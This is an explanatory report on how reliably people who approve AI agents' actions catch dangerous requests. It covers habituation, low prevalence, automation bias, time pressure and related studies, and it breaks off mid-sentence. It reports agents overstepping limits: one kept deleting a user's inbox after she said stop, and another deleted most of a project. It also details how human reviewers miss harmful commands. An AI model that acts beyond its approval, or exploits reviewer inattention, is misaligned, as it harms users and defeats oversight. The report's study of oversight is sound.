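# Reliability of the people who approve AI actions: complacency, pressure, fatigue, certification and two-person checks

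## What a sign-off is and how its reliability is measured

Besides answering questions, many AI systems now run commands on a computer, spend money, send messages, and recommend treatments or payments. When an action could do harm, developers often make the system propose it and wait until a person, the reviewer, approves it. Engineers call this a human in the loop. A sign-off is the reviewer's decision to approve or refuse one proposed action.

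Lawmakers and companies both rely on human oversight of AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. The protection this gives depends on how often the reviewer refuses an action that should not go ahead. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that researchers have studied similar questions in aviation, nuclear power and weapons systems for decades. They argue that today's AI is harder to oversee because of its scale and opacity, and because agents act on their own over many steps.

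### One approval from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to rework a program's login module. The agent, a language model that can operate other software, edits some files and then proposes to run the command `python3 setup.py`. The program around the model intercepts the command and checks whether it needs approval. Some systems ask the user about every command. Others let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine, and ask only when it tries to reach outside. A system may also compare the command with a list of dangerous patterns or with rules the user wrote earlier. Some systems no longer ask the user in ordinary cases. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions of the coding agent Claude Code on most plans have sent actions to an automated check by default since August 2026.

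The command needs approval, so the agent stops and a request appears. Wang and colleagues found that in most products the request consists of the raw command on a single line. The usual choices are yes, no, and some form of "always allow".

The reviewer has to read the request. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. People tend to describe themselves favorably in surveys, so careful reading is probably rarer than that.

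The reviewer must then understand what the action will do, which the command often does not reveal. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises any code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which gives this example, links uninformative requests to 31 of the 290 reports it analyses on agents and filesystems. The reviewer also can't count on finding the damage later. As Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code. Their survey of 203 developers suggests that people who review code carefully do not bring the same care to actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

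A reviewer who understands the command must still decide whether to approve it. Practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues considered both the possible damage and the fit with the task. Of those surveyed, 76.6% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 67.3% are less willing to grant a request that does not match what they asked for. Judging fit is harder to automate than judging damage, because it depends on what the reviewer wanted, and deleting a folder, for example, is fine during a clean-up but alarming during a bug fix.

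Last, the reviewer has to act, and a refusal has to stop the agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. She had asked for a sign-off in plain language, and no software enforced her request.

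If the reviewer fails to read, to understand or to judge well, the log shows the same thing each time: an approval.

### Other settings

People with no technical training face the same sequence when they use personal agents. Yan studied agents that spend, send, delete and read private data, where the reviewer may learn little from a tool's technical name about what it will do to their money or mail.

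In medicine the system usually offers advice. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that highlights suspected bleeding on a head scan and attaches a probability, and a radiologist then accepts or overrides the output. The radiologist can also look at the scan and form an independent opinion, which is an advantage over a developer looking at one line of text. Teachers could be in a similar position. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), subject experts checked the marks that an AI system had given to students' answers.

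Benefit offices and insurers can also use this arrangement. The system recommends paying, reducing or denying a claim, and an official confirms or overrides the recommendation. Here, "refuse" means rejecting the system's recommendation, so a reviewer's refusal may result in the claimant getting paid. Any harm from a careless approval falls on the claimant, whereas a developer who approves a bad command may well lose their own files.

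### What effective oversight requires

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere onlooker fails this condition. So does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The researcher with the inbox lacked causal power once the deletions had begun.
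- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would avert it. This does not have to be perfect knowledge, but a one-line command may not supply even the minimum.
- **Self-control.** The person can choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping their attention on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind drifts.
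- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. Someone who both uses a system and oversees it can have conflicting aims, and a developer who approves their own agent's commands is in that position, since they also want the task finished.

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility by the first three of these conditions. By this definition, a reviewer who had no way of knowing what the script contained was not morally responsible for what it did, even though the log records their approval. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

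The four conditions help diagnose a bad arrangement, but they do not set a numerical threshold for a tolerable one. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting needs, a question that requires measurement to answer.

### Approval rate, catch rate and false refusal rate

The approval rate is the share of all requests that the reviewer approves. Anyone with a log of the decisions can calculate it, and Anthropic puts it at 97% for permission prompts in Claude Code. The catch rate is the share of dangerous or wrong requests that the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. These two rates are much harder to measure because somebody has to know which requests were dangerous or wrong.

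Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses 9 of them and mistakenly refuses 5 of the 990 harmless ones, for a total of 14 refusals and an approval rate of 98.6%. A second reviewer pays no attention and refuses 30 requests at random. This reviewer approves 97% of requests but catches an average of 0.3 dangerous ones, and about three times in four catches none.

So the reviewer who approves more is by far the safer of the two. The reason is arithmetic. If p is the share of requests that are dangerous, then

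approval rate = 1 − [p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false refusal rate].

When p is 1%, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. The approval rate therefore depends almost entirely on how the reviewer treats harmless requests. At an approval rate of 97%, the reviewer refuses thirty requests in a thousand. Those thirty could include all ten dangerous requests or none of them, so the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%. A very high approval rate does limit the catch rate, since a reviewer who refuses only two requests can have caught at most two of the ten, but calculating that limit requires knowing how many requests were dangerous.

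The catch rate is not enough by itself either, since a reviewer who refuses everything scores 100%. Yan therefore also measured how many of the required actions still went through. In that experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action individually blocked roughly 60% of this overreach, about 20 percentage points more than a group that had set standing rules beforehand. Completion of the required actions stayed high in both groups.

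Estimates of the catch rate are also imprecise when dangerous requests are rare. Catching nine out of ten is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%, and it took 1,000 requests to collect those ten cases. This is why it is appealing to use seeded errors, which are known bad items that a tester plants among the real requests.

### Failing to see danger and being unwilling to refuse

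Two reviewers can approve the same dangerous request for different reasons. One may not recognise the danger, while the other suspects it and approves anyway. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, distinguishes between these two causes. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose applying it to people who oversee AI.

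In a sign-off, the signal is a dangerous request and the response is a refusal. Each request gives the reviewer a weaker or stronger impression of danger. The impressions from harmless requests form a bell curve, and those from dangerous requests form a second, overlapping bell curve with a higher average. The reviewer refuses any request whose impression of danger exceeds a threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the reviewer cannot distinguish the two kinds of request at all, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. The criterion, written c, gives the position of the threshold. Both follow from the two rates:

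d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. The careful reviewer's catch rate is 90%. The false refusal rate is 5 in 990, or about 0.5%, and its z is −2.57. This gives d′ = 1.28 + 2.57 = 3.85, which is very high, and c = −½ (1.28 − 2.57) ≈ 0.65. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approving. The random reviewer's rates are both 3%, so d′ is 0 and c is 1.88.

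The table adds two invented reviewers who each catch half of the dangerous requests. Its counts are averages.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 | 5 | 98.6% | 3.85 | 0.65 |
| Refuses 30 at random | 0.3 | 29.7 | 97.0% | 0 | 1.88 |
| Sees danger well, reluctant to refuse | 5 | fewer than 1 | 99.5% | 3.85 | 1.93 |
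| Sees danger poorly | 5 | 157 | 83.8% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A reluctant reviewer can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones as well as a careful reviewer can, but wants to be nearly certain before refusing. This may be because a refusal stalls the work or requires the reviewer to write a report. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to justify every override could discourage people from overriding. Making refusal easier would help this reviewer much more than better information would. A reviewer who is poor at recognizing danger needs requests that show what the command will do, or the expertise to work it out. Urging this reviewer to refuse more often would catch a few more dangerous commands but block a great many harmless ones.

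The right threshold depends on how rare danger is and how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the standard theory, the threshold is the odds against danger multiplied by the harm of a false refusal relative to that of a miss, and a reviewer should refuse when the evidence favours danger by more than this. In the example, the odds against danger are 99 to 1. The careful reviewer's threshold corresponds to evidence of about 12 to 1, which is best only if a miss is around eight times as harmful as a false refusal. That ratio seems far too low for a deleted production database. If a miss is a thousand times as harmful, a reviewer with the same sensitivity should accept about 91 false refusals to push the catch rate above 99%. A low false refusal rate can therefore indicate a badly placed threshold.

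Some experimental evidence suggests that the design of an AI system can by itself shift the threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Where the AI made a recommendation, people needed less evidence to say the theme was present, but their accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly from those of people working alone. Participants with more task knowledge had better sensitivity but no steadier a threshold. Because the task was a word puzzle in which "yes" meant that a theme was present, the direction of the shift does not carry over to approving commands. A test that scored only accuracy would have missed the shift, and the same risk applies to tests of people who approve commands.

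The formulas also assume two bell curves of equal width, and they don't work when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, as it is for a reviewer who approves everything. Analysts then have to adjust the counts slightly, and with only ten dangerous requests, that adjustment can change the result noticeably.

### Disagreement about what counts as dangerous

All of these measures depend on a set of correct answers, and people disagree about what those answers are. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that tests agents in simulated scenarios, pairs of annotators judged 160 complete records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. The annotators had the same written guidelines and a note on where the safety boundary lay, which is far more guidance than a reviewer gets from a one-line request. The paired annotators agreed on 128 records, or 80%. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of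 agents that operate phones, two experts sorted outputs into safe, unsafe and failed, and agreed on 85% of 40 borderline cases. People would presumably disagree less about routine commands than about test cases built around risk.

When dangerous requests are rare, even a small error rate in the answer key greatly distorts the measured catch rate. Suppose the key's writer wrongly marks 10 of the 990 harmless requests as dangerous. A flawless reviewer who refuses exactly the ten truly dangerous requests then scores 10 out of 20, a catch rate of 50%. Testers can avoid this by using only undisputed cases, but then they learn little about how well reviewers handle doubtful ones.

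Some of the disagreement is about values, so a more careful answer key won't remove it. Among the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 23.4% would never let an agent delete files and 56.1% would never grant it root access, meaning full control of the machine. Someone who would never allow a deletion would think a colleague who approved one had missed a danger, while the colleague may consider it an ordinary part of the job. Langer and colleagues note that measuring how well people detect unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness, so a benefits office would have to choose one before it could score its reviewers. The same issue arises in a milder form in Yan's experiment, which counts every action outside the original request as overreach. A participant who welcomed an unrequested extra and approved it is therefore scored as having let a bad action through.

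## Routine approval and the decline of attention

A reviewer's sensitivity and threshold can both change over a working day. A developer may read the first ten requests of the morning closely and approve the sixtieth without looking. If all sixty are harmless, the careful and careless approvals have the same result.

### How a run of harmless requests changes a reviewer

Routine approval first changes what a reviewer expects. After two hundred harmless commands in a row, the reviewer reasonably expects the next one to be harmless too, and wants stronger evidence before refusing it. The share of dangerous commands that the reviewer catches can then fall sharply, even if they are as good as ever at recognising danger.

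A reviewer with a d′ of 2.56 can catch 90% of dangerous requests while refusing 10% of harmless ones. If half of all requests are dangerous, no other threshold produces fewer mistakes. If only 1% are dangerous, the same threshold produces about 100 mistakes per thousand requests, 99 of them false refusals. To minimise mistakes, the reviewer would then have to raise the threshold, c, from 0 to about 1.79, which is the natural logarithm of the odds against danger (99 to 1) divided by d′. This reduces the total to about eight mistakes per thousand requests, but the reviewer now misses about seven of the ten dangerous requests, so the catch rate falls from 90% to about 30%. A simple count of mistakes ignores how much worse a missed danger can be than a false refusal.

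Reading the prompts also goes unrewarded. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), the median decision on a conventional approval prompt took 16 seconds. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer working at that pace spends about four and a half hours on prompts for each dangerous one. Someone who skips the reading saves those hours and gets the same result 999 times out of a thousand. The reviewer may not learn even from the exception, since some harmful actions leave no visible trace. Unlike raising the threshold, skipping the reading lowers sensitivity, because nobody can tell a dangerous command from a harmless one without reading it.

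Approving becomes a habit with enough repetition. In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which is probably an underestimate. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Something similar happens in visual search. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people who look for rare targets sometimes develop a bias in the movement itself, pressing "absent" too quickly and missing a target that is there.

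Surprise counteracts this decline in attention. In the same survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63.6% of respondents said they check a request more carefully when it is unexpected. That should help with a command that looks strange, but it does little with a command like `python3 setup.py`, which looks just like the fifty before it.

### Complacency, rare targets and automation bias

Psychologists studied these changes long before coding agents existed, and they distinguish three effects. Suppose the script behind `python3 setup.py` uploads the user's passwords. A developer who approves the command without opening the script, because the agent's earlier commands were fine, shows automation complacency. A developer who opens it, notices the upload and approves anyway, assuming the agent has a reason, shows automation bias. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things that seldom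 appear, and it occurs even without automation.

The founding experiment on complacency, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the switching one. Since some of them had a routine that was constantly poor, the consistency of its reliability seems to have mattered as well as the level.

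In a second comparison, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do only the monitoring, without steering or managing fuel. They then detected malfunctions very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other tasks to do. This result fits a developer who answers permission requests in the middle of other work better than a reviewer whose only job is to check. The developer also has an advantage over the people in the experiment, who saw no message when the flight routine missed a malfunction. Approval software halts the agent and requires an answer, so the developer can't miss the request, though they can still overlook what it contains.

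People miss a larger share of targets in visual searches when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered displays of overlapping, see-through images, an artificial version of baggage screening. When the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed quadrupled. Later studies have repeated the result with many kinds of image. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and report that the miss rate typically rises from 10% to between 30% and 40%, and occasionally higher. Professional radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

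The rarity of each kind of target also affects whether people notice it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a developer who often sees deletion commands and stays wary of them could still miss a kind of attack that appears once a year.

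Caruso and colleagues report that studies consistently trace the extra misses to a shifted threshold, with little change in sensitivity. In one leading account, rarity changes two thresholds, so searchers want more evidence before they call something a target and stop searching sooner. A one-line command needs hardly any searching, so mainly the demand for more evidence applies to it. Stopping early matters when the danger is somewhere in a script of several hundred lines.

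Feedback appears to strengthen the shift. When experimenters tell people after every trial whether they were right, people learn how rare targets are, because most trials turn out to have none. In studies of road hazards and of abnormal blood cells, the shift appeared only with feedback. A developer arguably gets this kind of feedback all day, since the agent runs the approved command and nothing breaks.

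The threshold may not fully explain the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute the misses mainly to mind wandering. People whose minds have wandered take in less evidence. This reduces their sensitivity, and asking them to be more suspicious would not restore it. Detection also falls during a long watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement, which can add to the problem.

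Automation bias is harder to isolate, because the person has to have contrary evidence in view and still follow the machine's output. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised medical trial that came close to isolating it, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. In the last block, they also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

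Neely reports that requiring some of the physicians to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance. In the final block, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Designers often propose this technique, called cognitive forcing, to counter automation bias.

In the final block every answer from the AI was wrong, so each correct diagnosis meant overriding it, and both groups still did so more often than not. But most of the physicians failed to notice that the system had broken. Only 12.5% of them, six people, volunteered that it had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. Reviewers can apparently reject a series of bad outputs without concluding that the system has changed.

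The share of the fall in accuracy due to automation bias depends on how well the same physicians would have done alone on the same recordings. Mismatched sound and image could mislead anyone, and writing down a first impression before consulting the AI would not help a physician who had based it on the wrong cue. Neely also notes that 38% of the participants were still in training, that the task tested a single skill, and that the failure was far more abrupt than most real ones. The judge-first method has no exact counterpart in command approval, because a developer has nothing to judge until the agent proposes a command.

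### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest direct test of command approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which ran in an environment created only for that purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's decision.

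The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's automated classifier, the check behind Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

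Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands later in sessions. The rate was about 17% early on and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

The decline from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, but habituation explains very little of the overall failure. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, which is only 36 fewer misses out of 910. Most testers approved a dangerous command before they had much time to form a habit during the session. They may have brought the habit from their daily work, not understood the command, or not cared.

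The testers may well not have cared, since the code belonged to somebody else and the environment was disposable. Among the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they are more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which is sensible for many real commands. Testers who thought nothing there could be harmed were correct. However, knowing that someone was watching should have made testers more careful. The relative strength of these two influences is unknown, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of what the same people would catch on their own production servers.

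The decline also does not prove that individual testers became less attentive. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the length of sessions or the point at which the dangerous command appeared. Without randomisation, the testers who reached fifty prompts may differ from those who did not. If one tester in six read every command and worked slowly, while the rest approved commands without reading them, the slow readers would rarely reach a fiftieth prompt. Late prompts would then go almost entirely to testers who never read any, and the catch rate would fall with the number of prompts even though no tester's behaviour changed. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to randomise the position of the dangerous command and count the testers whose sessions ended before they reached it.

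The published results don't include a false refusal rate, so it is unclear why the catch rate fell. Suppose testers refused 3% of harmless commands early in a session, when they caught 17% of harmful ones. Their d′, which measures how well they could tell the two kinds of command apart, would be 0.93. If they still refused 3% of harmless commands late in the session, when they caught 5% of harmful ones, d′ would have dropped to 0.24, presumably because they had stopped reading. But if they refused only 0.5% of harmless commands by then, d′ would still be 0.93. They would be reading as well as before but requiring much stronger evidence to refuse a command. The vendor must have had the data to decide between these two explanations, since every tester also answered ordinary prompts.

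Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in an article that announced auto mode as the new default. The company chose the task and the setting, and "clearly dangerous" commands may suit a classifier it built to block destructive and irreversible actions. These are reasons for a group with no commercial interest in the result to repeat the test with people working on projects they care about, though they don't make the count of 143 wrong.

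Two smaller experiments measured catch rates when bad requests were common. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, approved 55% of the bad requests and 91.7% of the good ones. In Yan's experiment, 34 people each decided on all 18 actions in the simulated day.

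| Experiment | Share of requests that were bad | Requests per person | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 12 | 45% | 8.3% | 1.26 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.81 |
| Anthropic, paid testers | one per session | varied, sometimes over 50 | 13.6% | not published | unknown |

The catch rate is by far the lowest where danger was rarest, as the low-prevalence effect would predict, but the experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish the cause. Many of the bad requests used by Hossain and colleagues looked harmless on their own, such as a request to send an approved recipient a file that the agent had earlier filled with forbidden data. Anthropic's commands were meant to be recognisable at sight, which makes the low catch rate more striking. The volunteers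 missed over half of the bad requests in a session of twelve decisions, which is far too few for boredom to be the explanation. Routine makes approval worse, but people who see only a bare prompt miss many bad requests even before approval becomes routine.

### Approvals in ordinary use

Records of ordinary work avoid the artificial setting of experiments, but nobody knows which of the recorded requests were dangerous. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The company takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve permission prompts by reflex.

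Users reject plans more often than commands, which shows that they are willing to refuse, but the cause of the difference is less certain. A plan describes an approach in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted, which a one-line command seldom allows. Rejecting a plan also steers the work early on, whereas refusing a command interrupts it. Many more plans than commands probably deserve rejection, since a plan can be safe and still be the wrong idea. Inattention probably explains some of the gap, but even fully attentive users could reject plans more often than commands.

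Many people go beyond quick approval and turn prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command. Another 43% have rules that allow, for example, every Python command, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62% of users had at some time used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

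A standing permission applies one decision to every later command of the same type. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a user of the coding tool Cursor who switched off its delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The decision was reasonable for the duplicates, but nothing prompted the user to reconsider it when the task changed. Of the 290 reports analysed in the paper, 80 involved users who had approved actions automatically. People seldom report automatic approvals that went well, so this figure does not measure how often they go badly.

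The 97% figure excludes commands that users have exempted from prompts through standing permissions. Most of these are routine commands that they would have approved, so the share of all actions that users stop must be below 3%.

The experiment by Yan gives some reason to doubt that people look harder at prompts when they see fewer of them. Participants who set standing rules beforehand saw an average of 10.9 prompts, against 18 for those who decided on every action. They chose the rule "ask me" in 114 of 140 cases, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for those who decided on every action. The comparison is loose because some participants had already banned certain kinds of action, so the groups did not see identical sets of requests. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

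Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, with 11,429 reviews in all. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a person reviews before they enter a project. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

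Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good. They may have been under pressure from a growing backlog, as the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have stopped looking closely. The researchers favour the third explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most.

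Fewer review comments do not necessarily mean that reviewers are paying less attention. People comment largely to explain what is wrong, so an equally attentive reviewer who finds less wrong will comment less. The comparison with human authors is also ambiguous. Over the same months, approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell while approval of agents' work rose. This rules out the explanation that reviewers became more lenient overall, but improvement in the agents could also produce this pattern, and all four of the main agents received updates in 2025.

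Approval rose with the number of agent pull requests a person had reviewed and hardly at all with the date, which is better evidence against the explanation that agents simply improved over time. But experienced reviewers may have learned to give agents better instructions, and so received better code. Settling the question would require a measure of how many defects got through, which Yu and colleagues do not have.

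### Experienced users interrupt more often

People can approve actions less carefully without supervising less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

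Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens and therefore rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Among the practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. For most actions this is a sensible way to supervise, because catching a mistake a minute late does little harm if it can be undone. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by agents its customers had built, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

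The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it first appears. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the increase slight and notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. Part of the increase may arise because an agent that never pauses for permission works for longer at a stretch, which gives users more time to interrupt it, whereas a user who is asked for permission can refuse instead of interrupting. The people with 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have supervised it differently from the start.

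In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have averted harm, but none of the common reasons was explicitly about danger. Users seem to interrupt mostly to improve the agent's work, and a person can pay close attention to quality but little to safety.

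Interruption also fails for the actions where a sign-off matters most, because a deletion or a password leak is over before a watching user can react. Someone who switches on full automatic approval can no longer refuse any action in advance, including the 0.8% that are irreversible. Some people who stop approving actions don't watch the agent closely either. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40.2% of respondents said they sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring.

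If experienced users were deliberately focusing their attention on the actions that matter most, they would be expected to keep approving the riskiest ones individually and stop doing so for the rest. The closest available figures are by task complexity instead of risk. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Its examples of complex work include writing a compiler, where less human involvement seems harmless enough, but also autonomously finding unknown security flaws in software.

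## Too many decisions, too little time

Even an alert reviewer can run out of time. Reviewers rarely control how fast requests arrive, how many their employer expects them to handle, or who is waiting for the answer.

### A time budget

If a careful review takes three minutes, one person can review 20 requests an hour and would need five hours to review 100.

The reviewer can let the queue grow. If 100 requests keep arriving every hour, 640 are waiting at the end of an eight-hour day, which is another 32 hours of work. The agents are idle while they wait, so the people who want the work done will complain long before the day ends. It would take five reviewers to review every request carefully and keep up.

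A lone reviewer who has to keep up could read 20 of every 100 requests and approve the rest unread. If careful reading catches 90% of dangerous requests and the reviewer picks the 20 at random, the catch rate falls to 18%. Spending 36 seconds on every request also gives 18% if the chance of spotting danger grows in proportion to reading time, but often it doesn't grow that way. The danger in a command that deletes a folder is visible within seconds, so 36 seconds may be plenty. An upload hidden on line 300 of a script might take the full three minutes to find, and a reviewer who stops after 36 seconds would then miss it. A reviewer who can tell at a glance which requests deserve attention does better. If the 20 chosen requests include half of the dangerous ones, the catch rate is 45%.

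Three minutes is only an illustration. Hossain and colleagues tested volunteers who took 16 seconds per request. At that pace, 100 requests take about 27 minutes, but the volunteers missed more than half of the bad ones.

Delays start well before the work exceeds the hours available. Eighteen requests an hour need only 54 minutes of careful review. But if they arrive at random times, some come in bunches, and by standard queueing theory the average request waits about 13 minutes before the reviewer opens it. If a manager staffs for the average load, agents will sit idle waiting for approval and the reviewer will seem slow.

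Security teams have faced similar numbers for years. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey in which these teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not act on 67% of them, and considered 83% to be false positives. Reviewing that many alerts at three minutes each would take 224 hours. The survey came from Vectra AI, a security vendor that benefits if the problem looks large. A security team can ignore an alert and get on with other work, but an ignored approval request leaves an agent waiting, which gives the reviewer an extra reason to clear the queue by approving.

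Reviewers can be under the most pressure when their mistakes would do the most harm. Conklin and colleagues imagine a sailor who monitors the cybersecurity of a submarine's network, with nearly a thousand connected devices, while also tracking nearby vessels and planning the use of weapons. The sailor is busiest when the submarine is at shallow depth, in a crowded passage and keeping radio silence. An intrusion would then do the most damage, and the crew could not call anyone on shore for help. The researchers present this as a concept and have not yet tested whether such conditions make people review worse. A developer using agents to repair a live outage could face similar pressure, with more and riskier commands to approve while customers wait.

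### When more review lets more danger through

If every review uses up some attention, asking a person to check more actions could make the whole system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this. An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run without approval and the rest go to a reviewer, so lowering the threshold gives the reviewer more actions to check.

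The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action. It depends on ℓ, the number of reviews done so far:

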